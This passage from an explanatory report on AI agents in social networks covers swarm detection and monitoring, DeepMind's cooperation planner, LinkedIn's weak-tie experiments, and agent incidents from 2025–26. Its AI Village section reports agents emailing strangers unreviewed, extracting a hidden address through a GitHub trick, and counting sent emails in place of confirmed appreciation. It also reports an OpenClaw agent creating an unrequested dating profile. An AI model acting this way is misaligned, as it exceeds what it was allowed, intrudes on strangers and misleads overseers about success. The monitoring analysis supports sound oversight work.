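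For tie rewiring, the most important assumption is that the network is fixed. Much of the effect in the Yale experiment came from offers to leave defectors, which this model doesn't allow. People on a real site could cut ties with bots that didn't help them, which might prevent much of the crowding out. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, review models in which a controller acts on the network itself, but those models concern the spread of opinions.

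So the percentages may well be wrong for real networks, but the governance problem arises whenever the effect of adding one more bot depends on how many there are already. That is likely wherever people have limited time for one another.

### Harms that an audit of one agent can miss

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem that an AI system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. They point out that developers test systems in isolation even though the systems will interact once people use them.

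They demonstrate this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions correctly from the original articles, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was four to five percentage points per rewrite, which an auditor who looked at only one rewrite might well let pass. Newer models would probably lose less each time, but small losses still add up if enough agents pass a story along.

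Ties can shift similarly. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may come to deal with other agents more than with people, because agents answer faster or cost less, and may become more central in the network than anyone intended. They mention a harmless early case in which bots meant to improve discussion on an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members.

They therefore want monitors to measure the network as well as the agents in it. Useful measures include the proportions of contacts between two people, between a person and an agent, and between two agents. Monitors could also look for clusters of agents and track how central the agents become. In the two-operator example, the contact proportions would have shown the problem at once.

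Monitoring achieves little unless somebody can act on it. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses when a system crosses a threshold, like the trading halt during the American stock market crash of May 2010. They also suggest limiting how many agents interact, through either a technical cap or something like congestion pricing. Congestion pricing suits the two-operator case well because each extra bot would cost more as the network filled up, which would give the second operator a reason to stop early. But someone, probably the platform, must still count the bots and collect the charge.

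### Watching for malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) deals with operators who, unlike the two in the example, have something to hide. Christakis co-authored this paper, the Yale study and the model. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses as they go, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could map a community, join it, and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. It could also harass one person through thousands of apparently unconnected accounts.

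So far this is mostly a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up on Africa, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI supplying volume. Large campaigns also don't necessarily work. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's accounts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

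The *Science* paper proposes three kinds of monitoring:

1. Platforms would continuously scan live activity for patterns of coordination that independent accounts would be unlikely to produce, and outsiders would audit the detectors publicly. The detectors would look at who acts together and when, so nobody would have to rule on whether a post is true.
2. Researchers would release AI agents into artificial networks that copy a platform's structure, posting rhythm and recommendation system. The traces they leave would show where the detectors fail.
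3. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, would pool evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

The observatory would see more than any one platform does, but it could not order anyone to stop. It would centralize monitoring, while enforcement would still depend on national regulators acting on its reports.

Detecting coordination would also not stop two honest operators whose agents together exceed what the network can take, because they never coordinated. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few models, and agents with the same model may behave alike even when their owners have never met, so a detector based on similarity could flag a thousand unrelated personal assistants as one campaign. A network audit therefore has to count agents and measure how they affect human contact, as well as look for coordination.

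### Who would need what data

| Question for an auditor | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| How many accounts are agents? | A list of agent accounts | Each operator, for its own agents. The platform has it only if agents declare themselves or it detects them |
| Are agents displacing human contact? | Records of who interacts with whom, over time | The platform |
| What are the agents trying to do? | Their instructions and rules | Each operator, and in part the model provider |
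| Are people better or worse off? | What people earn, whom they keep in touch with, how they feel about it | Often nobody, without a survey |

No single party can fill in the whole table. Schroeder and colleagues say in their follow-up that platforms already have much of the information needed to detect coordination, and call for independent audits and access for researchers. But a platform may not want to look hard, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures on which its revenue depends. The *Science* paper therefore suggests commercial penalties, such as removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets.

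Hammond and colleagues note that a model provider may need information that only a rival has to learn how their agents behave together. Joint testing would help, but commercial secrecy makes it difficult. They suggest that governments could broker such tests through their AI safety institutes. Agent identifiers, if operators adopted them, would make the first row of the table much easier to complete.

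### False positives and surveillance

Real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and Schroeder and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell a movement from a swarm. Attackers can make this harder by training their agents to imitate a movement. People may also falsely accuse opponents of being bots to discredit them.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many people. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 10,000 of them agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human. If the site suspended them all automatically, it would cut thousands of people off from their contacts, which is itself a large network intervention. The *Science* paper proposes that companies tell users promptly when an account is flagged and provide a way to correct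 mistakes.

The same detector is much more useful for estimating a total. It flags 1.89% of all accounts. An auditor who knows its error rates can subtract the 1% false-alarm rate and divide by 0.89, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, to get the true share of 1% without accusing any particular account. The total is what matters for a problem like the two-operator overshoot, so there is a good case for using detectors to measure networks well before anyone uses them to punish accounts. The estimate depends on the error rates staying accurate, and attackers will try to change them.

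Surveillance is the more serious objection. To watch for coordination, someone has to record who talks to whom and when, and a government could use those records to find dissidents. The follow-up paper gives the example of Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal details and deleted posts that called people to protest. A detector might well treat both habits as suspicious. The paper also describes how the Ethiopian government uses the language of fact-checking in its propaganda, so a body that calls itself an observatory could be a branch of the state. In Uganda, when a platform removed accounts linked to the government during the 2021 election, the government responded by blocking social media.

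Hammond and colleagues recommend research on monitoring that preserves privacy. For example, computing on encrypted data could let an auditor learn a total without reading individual records. This would suit the measures of human and agent contact, which are only counts. It would be far less useful for investigating a suspected swarm, because an investigator eventually has to look at particular accounts. Schroeder and colleagues, in the *Science* paper, would limit their observatory to narrowly defined data and vetted researchers. That seems a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle who does the vetting. In a repressive state, the vetting may be done by the body users most need protection from.

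## Networks with one operator: a trained planner and LinkedIn

When one organisation runs every agent in a network, it can count them, compare one rule with another and switch them all off. Two systems show how much this control helps. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a planner that suggested ties among people playing for money in groups of 16. LinkedIn varied the introductions it suggested to more than 20 million members, and researchers later analysed who found jobs. The players had agreed to take part in a study, but nobody asked LinkedIn's members for their consent.

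### Training a planner on simulated people

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used the same payoffs as the Yale game, in which cooperating cost five cents per neighbour. Groups played 15 rounds without knowing how many to expect. One program, the planner, made all the suggestions.

After each round, the planner received a map of every tie in the group and each player's latest choice. It kept no memory of earlier rounds. It could recommend making or breaking a tie between any two players, and the players could refuse.

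Nobody wrote the planner's rule. It developed through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. This takes far more games than people can play, so McKee and colleagues trained it on simulated players:

1. They recorded 560 people playing without the trained planner and fitted formulas to their behaviour. One formula gave a simulated player's chance of cooperating, based on how many neighbours she had, how many of them had cooperated, and a personal disposition. Another gave her chance of accepting a suggestion.
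2. The planner started with random suggestions and practised for up to 50 million simulated rounds. Its score combined the players' earnings with a measure of the quality of its recommendations.
3. The researchers trained 30 versions from different random starting points. These learned similar strategies, and the researchers tested one of the best on people.

They compared it with three other ways of making suggestions. One of them, "cooperative clustering", is a fixed rule based on the Yale work. It first separates defectors from cooperators, then connects cooperators to one another.

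| Suggestions | Groups | People | Cooperating in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ties fixed) | 11 | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 208 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 208 | 77.7% |

Cooperation began at 69.5% on average across the four conditions, and it rose only with the trained planner.

However, groups with the Yale bots that helped people leave defectors ended at 79.4% cooperation, even though those bots had only local information. The two studies are hard to compare because the Yale game lasted twice as long, used players recruited elsewhere and offered different chances to rewire. Still, these results are not evidence that seeing the whole network produces more cooperation. The planner differed more clearly from the Yale bots in how it treated defectors.

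### Keeping defectors connected

The planner almost always recommended connecting two cooperators and breaking a tie between two defectors. For pairs of one cooperator and one defector, it recommended a new tie in 58% of the cases where it could, and breaking an existing tie in 50%. It suggested fewer ties between defectors and cooperators over time. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions to connect with cooperators in each of the first four rounds and 0.9 in each of the last four.

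The groups developed a well-connected core made up almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors tended to move to the edge, where they had few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

This needs explaining, because the engaged bots at Yale also introduced defectors to cooperators, and cooperation collapsed. Suppose that y9, the defector from the earlier example, has five neighbours, two of whom cooperate. If an engaged bot introduces him to the cooperator j2, he has six neighbours, and cooperating would cost him $0.30 a round instead of $0.25. The planner would also suggest that he cut his ties to the three defectors. If he did, he would have three neighbours, all cooperators, and cooperating would cost $0.15. Based on the Yale regression, that should make him more likely to cooperate.

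He would still earn more by defecting. Under the planner, defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators, so the planner cannot have succeeded by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have contributed. j2 pays five cents a round for a neighbour who may never reciprocate. Earnings were more equal under the planner than in the other conditions, but the method depends on cooperators being patient with such neighbours.

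Data on the whole network could make it workable to keep a cooperator such as j2 connected to a defector such as y9. The planner can identify which of y9's ties lead to other defectors, and which cooperators have enough cooperative neighbours to absorb the losses from one defector. A bot that used only j2's earnings would advise her to cut her tie to y9.

But a follow-up experiment suggests that the wide view is less important than it seems. McKee and colleagues wrote a much simpler "encouragement" planner, which used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. It recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. Across 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner did.

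So the researchers may have needed a central view to discover the strategy, but the planner didn't need one to carry it out. Separate bots with different owners could perhaps carry it out too, each looking at one pair of people, if they shared the same table of probabilities and a common clock, though nobody has tested this.

The simple version also helps auditors, who can read a table of probabilities far more easily than a neural network. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) similarly turns what a simulated planner learned about sharing out resources into rules based on available resources and each member's number of ties.

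McKee and colleagues also tested whether more ties alone would sustain cooperation. One planner matched the trained planner's number of ties but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell. Another connected people as densely as it could, and cooperation fell about twice as fast as in groups with fixed ties. This is a warning for any site that measures success by how many connections its users make.

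### LinkedIn's experiments with weak ties

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts to members. It is a limited agent, since it chooses the introductions but leaves members to send and accept the invitations. It combined predictions of whether a member would invite a person, whether that person would accept, and how much the two would interact afterwards.

The experiments tested a sociological theory, "the strength of weak ties", which holds that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work. Friends tend to hear the same news, while acquaintances hear about openings elsewhere. The theory is hard to test by observation because people looking for work also make more contacts.

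LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of the feature, some of which produced more weak ties than others. The first wave of the experiment, in 2015, covered more than 4 million people, nearly all in the United States. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million worldwide. During the second wave, members made about 2 billion new ties and 70 million job applications, and started 600,000 new jobs. These are totals for the period, so they don't measure the experiment's effect.

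Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford later analysed both waves and published the results in *Science* in 2022. One of their measures of a tie's strength was

strength = *M* / (*Dᵢ* + *Dⱼ* − *M* − 2)

where *M* is the number of contacts the two people share and *Dᵢ* and *Dⱼ* are their total numbers of ties. Once Ben and Dev know each other, they have three ties each and share only Carla, so the strength of their tie is 1/(3 + 3 − 1 − 2), or 1/3. Carla is one of the three other people they know between them.

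The researchers counted a "job transmission" when someone joined a company where a contact had started at least a year earlier, if the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. A transmission counted this way doesn't prove that the contact helped.

To isolate the effect of the ties, the researchers used only the differences in new ties that the random assignment caused. Weaker ties led to more jobs, up to a point, although the ordinary correlation had suggested that stronger ties did. The chance that a tie led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell. Ties between people who exchanged messages least often helped most.

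The effect also varied by industry. Weak ties led to more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, and strong ties led to more applications in industries that rely on it less. A single setting for everyone would therefore suit some members better than others.

The study measured whether a member's new ties led to jobs for that member. When Ben gets a job through Dev, another applicant may miss out on it, and the published estimates also don't show how often that happened. Better introductions may raise the total number of good matches, or they may partly change who gets the same jobs.

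### The dispute over consent

LinkedIn said it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, according to a New York Times report by Natasha Singer, reprinted in the NZ Herald. It also described the research as done "without any experimentation on members". That description is hard to reconcile with the study, which refers to millions of "experimental subjects". The privacy policy allowed LinkedIn to use personal data for research, and a separate policy barred outside researchers from experimenting on members, but neither stated that LinkedIn might do so itself.

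Craig Klugman, a bioethicist, argues in The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent* that people give informed consent only if they know the risks, can ask questions and can refuse. By his count, a LinkedIn member would have had to read 46 pages of legal text to learn that the company could experiment on them, and the only way to refuse was to close the account. He accepts that some studies have to hide their purpose from participants, but researchers in those studies explain it afterwards, and LinkedIn did not.

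The best defence of LinkedIn is that it had to choose some version of the feature anyway, and giving everyone the same untested version would not have shown whom it hurt. Correlational studies had also pointed towards strong ties, so LinkedIn was not withholding a known benefit. Sinan Aral of MIT, who co-wrote the study, said the aim was to learn from the experiment and then offer everyone a better algorithm.

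That argument would be stronger if LinkedIn had changed People You May Know in response to the study. Singer reported that the company had not done so but had used the findings in other tools, including one that tells members when a contact is hiring.

Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author, said, "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job." The results don't support a claim that strong. Two of the 2019 versions, given to about 1.8 million members in total, led people to form fewer weak ties than the comparison version. The average difference was well under one tie per person, so the expected loss to any member was tiny. But if weak ties help people find jobs, some members were probably worse off.

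Addressing Klugman's complaint doesn't require banning such tests. LinkedIn could have let members opt out of experiments and told participants about the test when it ended. Neither step would have revealed in advance which version they had. Opting out would not have protected everyone, though, because members who opted out could still have received invitations from people in the experiment.

### Polarisation and the visibility of minorities

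LinkedIn's researchers studied jobs, but new ties also affect which opinions people hear. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) simulated an algorithm that is more likely to introduce people who already share many contacts. Although the simulated users did not try to avoid disagreement, the algorithm created close-knit groups in which opposing opinions could persist. When some users' opinions moved towards those of the other group and other users reacted against that group, introducing people who shared few contacts moderated opinions.

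A later model from Santos's group varies two kinds of similarity. In Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, each user repeatedly accepts a suggested contact and drops an existing one at random, and then everyone's opinion shifts under the influence of their neighbours. The chance that the algorithm suggests a particular person is

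*P* = *ρH* + (1 − *ρ*)*S*

where *H* is higher for people with similar opinions, *S* is higher for people with more shared contacts, and *ρ* is the weight on opinions. An exponent sets how strongly the algorithm favours similarity. If Ben shares four contacts with one stranger and one with another, the first stranger's *S* is about four times as high when the exponent is 1, and about sixteen times as high when it is 2.

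Matching on opinions produced polarisation once the exponent reached about 1, while matching on shared contacts needed a higher exponent. Matching on shared contacts divided people in the 2021 model, but giving it a little weight kept the network in one piece and favoured moderate views when the algorithm matched strongly on opinions.

The comparison also matters in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026). In its simulation, introducing people to friends of friends caused more polarisation than letting them connect with anyone who shared their opinion, and it broke the network into many small pieces.

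Real users do not accept every suggestion, and evidence from real platforms is less alarming. For *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) created 20 Twitter accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. Each started by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed accounts suggested by Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, and half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. The networks built from suggestions had the dense ties of an echo chamber, but they were less politically uniform than the networks built from retweets and offered fewer chances to see false or misleading claims about the election.

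Twenty silent accounts are a small sample, and the site has changed since. The comparison is still useful because removing the algorithm would not leave people with a politically balanced set of friends. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used a similar design to examine how the accounts someone follows also influence which posts the site selects.

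*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes a different problem, found in an audit of X (formerly Twitter). The researchers collected more than 2.5 million friend suggestions from 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024. They used the suggestions to reconstruct the recommender's embedding, an internal map that places similar users close together. One direction on the map closely matched users' left–right positions, with a correlation of 0.887.

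The reconstruction is approximate. Given one account that X had suggested and one that it had not, it ranked the suggested one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The audit also doesn't show that the suggestions polarised anyone. But it is good evidence that a recommender can learn people's politics even when nobody has set it up to do so. A company can therefore sort people by their political opinions while truthfully saying that it never collected them.

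Recommendation algorithms can also make minorities harder to find. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis that reprints work from 2022, describes tests of five such algorithms on artificial networks with a majority and a minority. The algorithms could reduce the minority's visibility, especially when members of both groups preferred ties with the other group. On a site like LinkedIn, where being seen can lead to work, this loss of visibility could matter to minority members even if the average member benefits.

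The 2026 review *Consensus or conflict?* found that the relationship between recommender systems and polarisation depends on conditions. The evidence was strongest on what people see and weaker on whether it changes their attitudes. Link recommendation is thus a plausible cause of polarisation, and operators should test for it rather than assume it on every site.

### What central control adds

The five questions have clearer answers here than they would on a site with many unrelated operators.

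| Question | Trained planner | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The researchers, who rewarded players' earnings and the quality of recommendations | LinkedIn, whose system predicted invitations, acceptances and later interaction |
| Who could see its actions? | The researchers, who published data from the games | LinkedIn, which controls access to individual records |
| Did the affected people agree? | Players consented to the study and could refuse suggestions | Members accepted general terms and could ignore suggestions, but nobody asked them about the experiments |
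| Who could stop it? | The researchers | LinkedIn |
| Who answered afterwards? | The researchers, to other scientists | LinkedIn and the study's authors, to journalists and other scientists |

The strongest argument for a single operator is that it can run a controlled comparison. LinkedIn's correlations were in the wrong direction, and only random assignment corrected them. An outsider with a complete list of ties but no power to vary the suggestions could have reached the wrong conclusion. Such a test would be much harder to run where dozens of firms introduce the same people, because each firm's suggestions would mix with the others'.

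When a network has one operator, critics also have someone to question. LinkedIn answered some of Singer's questions, which was weak accountability under Bovens's definition. It explained itself to a journalist and risked its reputation, but it did not directly answer a question about how it had considered the long-term effects on members' jobs and incomes, and no one in the report had the power to make it answer.

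The operator also decides what outsiders can check. Anyone who wants to replicate the LinkedIn study with individual records must ask the company, which grants access at its sole discretion. Two of the study's authors were current or former employees with a significant financial interest in Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner. Publishing the study still deserves credit, because platforms rarely publish such experiments, as *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) points out. If a company publishes only the tests it likes, outsiders may get a flattering picture even if every published study is accurate.

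Releasing source code isn't enough to let outsiders assess a recommendation system. Twitter published the code for its recommendation systems in March 2023 but withheld trained models and key parameters. Duskin and colleagues note that it also continued to restrict the data outsiders would need to assess the systems. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to rebuild part of the system using data from volunteers' browsers.

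Google DeepMind ran the planner study, and its own ethics committee reviewed it. MIT's ethics board approved the LinkedIn study, though Klugman questions what the board saw and debated. LinkedIn had designed the tests to improve its product, and the idea of using them to study weak ties came after the first wave, so academic review could not have protected the members in that wave.

How well central control works also depends on the operator's goal. LinkedIn's feature predicted whether people would connect and interact. Those outcomes may often go along with finding work, but close friends could score well on both and still bring no news of jobs. The goal McKee and colleagues chose was closer to the players' interests, because every player wanted to earn money. On a real site people want different things, so even a well-meaning operator would have to decide whose interests to put first.

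McKee and colleagues therefore ask who should direct and fund such systems, and say that affected communities should be able to steer, resist or withdraw from them. A single operator makes that easier in one respect, because a community has to negotiate with only one party. But it also makes refusal harder when leaving means giving up one's professional contacts, as it does on LinkedIn.

The evidence supports keeping the operator's ability to run experiments and stop them, while giving other people a say over its goals and access to its records. A platform could let an independent body choose some of the outcomes the platform measures, such as the visibility of minorities or the number of members who lose contacts, and require the platform to publish the results, flattering or not. This would apply where one company already has control and knows far more about the effects than the people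 it introduces, so it would not need a new central authority over every agent on the internet.

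## Agents that contacted people or signed them up unasked

LinkedIn's members had at least joined the site, but in two incidents from the winter of 2025–26, AI agents affected people who had agreed to much less. In December, agents in the AI Village experiment sent unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators. In February, the news agency AFP reported that a student's AI assistant had opened a dating profile for him without his direction. Another profile on the same site used photos of a woman who had no agent.

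### The AI Village's week of kindness

Sage, an American non-profit, has run the AI Village since April 2025 to see what agents do with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal. Each agent has its own Gmail account and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. Sage's staff try hard not to interfere. Its director, Adam Binksmith, writes in *How the AI Village works* that they usually send between one and four steering messages a week.

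On 22 December 2025, Sage gave ten agents until the end of the week to perform as many kind acts for people as they could manage. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. The project's log, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), gives this sequence:

- **22 December:** Claude Opus 4.5, an agent that runs on Anthropic's model of the same name, sends eleven thank-you emails to software developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 sends 24.
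- **23 December:** Haiku's count reaches 31. Opus sends 12 emails, and Claude Sonnet sends 14 to people who blog about crafts.
- **24 December:** Haiku writes to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, among others. The agents' total reaches 118 acts.
- **25 December:** The total reaches 157. Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known AI researchers receive emails.
- **26 December:** Binksmith bans emails to anyone who hasn't written first. The agents start preparing code contributions instead, and 37 minutes later he bans comments and proposed code changes on GitHub too.

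The number of strangers the agents contacted is unclear. The log's heading gives "hundreds" of emails, but the 157 acts seem to include thanks that agents sent to one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the log's summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

By Christmas Day, only one recipient, a woman who runs a chair-caning business, had clearly welcomed an email. Under Sage's definition, the total was therefore much closer to one than to 157. The agents had replaced that definition with one they could check themselves. They looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked that the sent folder had grown.

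The best-documented email went to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed how it was sent in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), using the data behind the project's website. Opus found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which makes GitHub show the author's email address even if their profile hides it. About six minutes later, it sent him six paragraphs of praise that no person had reviewed.

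Opus then listed candidates for its next email, including Torvalds and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript. Haiku had written to both the day before, and Sage had asked the agents not to all contact the same people. Even with a shared chat, the ten agents could barely keep track of whom they had already thanked. Agents with separate owners would have no way to do so, and a famous programmer could hear from all of them.

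Pike responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky. Dan Abramov, another programmer, wrote back that spamming people is not kindness and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop."

Opus can't have found both replies at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, as the log records, because Willison's reconstruction shows that Opus emailed van Rossum 18 minutes later. An agent's comment on the complaints also mentions Binksmith's new policy, which dates from December 26, so Sage had probably imposed its rule before the agents read the complaints. Binksmith attributed the change to Pike's reaction and to other people's responses, which were more negative than Sage had predicted.

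The emails disclosed their source. The one Pike received named the model and the project, and included a notice that conversations with the system are public by default. But he could read this only after the email had arrived, so the disclosure gave him no chance to decline it. The notice may have made it harder to object, since anyone who replied could expect the reply to be published. The signature also directed some of the anger at the wrong company. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

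### Human review or open-ended observation

Willison accepts that agents make mistakes, but he objects to Sage letting them write to strangers without human review. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

Binksmith replied that Sage wants to learn how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, so the agents have to be able to reach the outside world. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes another part of his reply, in which he called observing agents on open-ended goals "generally valuable and important". *My pitch for the AI Village* adds that most benchmarks don't let an AI recruit people to help it, and that open-ended runs may reveal abilities nobody thought to look for.

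This argument has some merit, because the week showed that agents whose goal depended on other people's appreciation would instead count the emails they sent. But human review would have preserved most of that finding. If an agent must submit a recipient and a draft for review, its request shows its poor judgement whether or not anyone sends the email. Sage would have lost the strangers' reactions, but volunteers could have supplied at least some of those. Review would also have been quick, since checking 157 messages at two minutes each takes a little over five hours.

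Sage also had a warning. In November it reported that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, which limited the harm. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed its instructions then. Under Thompson's standard for executives, the only question is whether mistakes of that kind were probable, and by December Sage knew that they were.

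Sage later introduced the review its critics had asked for. An agent must now submit the recipient and content for approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. Staff approve a request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents had often overestimated that value or failed to consider it.

Agents may still reply to people who wrote to them first, and they may contact AIs outside the Village without asking. The exception for AIs seems harmless as long as most of those AIs don't represent anyone. But on a site where agents act for their owners, it would let an agent reach a person through their agent.

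The rule also relies on the agent obeying an instruction not to send the message after a refusal. As Willison realised, closing the agents' Gmail accounts would not fully solve the problem either, because an agent with a browser could open a free webmail account elsewhere. The reviewers' workload may also grow. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a Village of 27 agents running eight hours a day.

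### OpenClaw, Moltbook and Jack Luo's profile

Sage could change the rules for all its agents overnight. Nobody can do that for OpenClaw, because every copy may have a different operator.

OpenClaw is a program that people download and run on their own computers. The user connects it to a language model and sends it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram, much as one would message a colleague. It can then open files, send emails and buy things online. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian, created it in November 2025 to organise his own digital life. (Another OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a software maintainer.)

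Moltbook was a site like Reddit whose users were agents. Owners set up OpenClaw agents and told them to join. Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents, whereas earlier demonstrations of agents interacting had mostly involved tens or hundreds, according to Clark in *Import AI 443*, a newsletter from early February 2026.

Moltbook did not securely tie agents to their owners. Security flaws reportedly made it easy for people to impersonate agents and publish fake posts, according to eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*. Readers could not be sure whether an agent had written a post or whose agent it was.

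OpenAI hired Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, in February to work on personal agents, but this doesn't by itself give OpenAI control over the copies of OpenClaw on other people's computers. In March, Meta said it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders, and the site's reported vulnerabilities had since been fixed, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents. A directory run by one large company might make agents easier to oversee, but Meta did not disclose its plans.

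While Moltbook was in the news, programmers built MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and a company called Nectar AI made its own version. *When machines do the flirting*, an AFP report published in The Straits Times, describes the case of Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. Luo had told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do. The agent created a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates for him. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile did not authentically show who he was.

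The third "most wanted" profile on Nectar AI's site belonged to "June Wu", who had nine matches. Its photos showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. She told AFP that she had no AI agent, did not use dating apps, and wanted the profile taken down.

Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos. He pointed out that agents on MoltMatch could only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, the agent did not steal the photos. The site had limited what agents could do on it but had not made sure whose photos they used.

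### Three missing consents

Luo, the agent's owner, had given it some permission, since an instruction to join "other platforms" literally covers a dating site. Agents often have to read instructions broadly to be useful. But a dating profile tells strangers that its owner is available and describes his character, whereas a profile on a programming forum commits him to very little. An agent could reasonably join sites on its own but ask before it presents its owner in a new role. Asking Luo would have been easy, since OpenClaw users already talk to their agents by text message.

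Pike, Abramov and van Rossum were recipients, and an agent can't ask a stranger for permission to make contact without already contacting them. People can get around this by saying in advance that they welcome contact. The Village agents tried this on 26 December, when a community member suggested a site where people could request help. Within hours the agents had built a form with consent boxes and a limit on the number of requests, but Sage's approval did not arrive that day. Under Sage's later system, its staff judge on the recipient's behalf, which is worthwhile but does not replace the recipient's consent.

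Chong's only connection to the "June Wu" profile was that it depicted her. She had no agent to instruct and received no message she could decline, and nothing in the sign-up process identified her. The owners of the agents that matched with "June Wu" also had reason to complain, because they could have believed they were about to meet Chong.

### What a double opt-in would have stopped

Clawmistry, another matchmaking site for agents, claims in a press release to have a consent gate, the safeguard that the Yale game lacked. It describes the process like this:

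1. An agent reads the site's instructions and registers itself. Its owner then claims it by verifying their identity through email and social media.
2. The agent writes a dating profile. Every six hours it posts an update, searches for up to ten compatible agents and chats with them. Agents become "friends" by messaging each other, and no human has to approve it.
3. If two agents both want a match, they give their owners a compatibility report and a summary of the chat.
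4. The owners' contact details change hands only if both owners agree.

The last step, a double opt-in, suits two people who have each chosen to use the site, but it would have helped much less in these incidents.

| Affected person | What the gate would prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | A match getting his contact details without his agreement | His agent writes a profile and chats about him |
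| Pike | Nothing, because he never joined the site | An agent emails him from outside |
| Chong | Nothing, because the impostor would be the one to agree | Her photos appear under another name |

The gate comes too late for Luo, because step 3 would already have given another owner a summary of what the agents had said. According to Clark, OpenClaw gives an agent access to everything on its owner's computer, so a stranger could learn private facts about Luo before he had agreed to anything. He needed a gate before step 2, where he could read the profile and approve or delete it.

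Bumble, an established dating app, has a more careful AI matchmaker. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bumble launches AI matchmaker to address widespread dating app burnout*, members talk to the AI and can choose which topics from those conversations it may share with a potential match. The matchmaker notifies both people when it finds a match and does not write messages for them.

Clawmistry's gate would not have protected Chong, because its questions go only to whoever controls the account. An impostor with a fake social media profile and an email address might well pass step 1. To protect her, the site would have to check that the account holder is the person in the photos.

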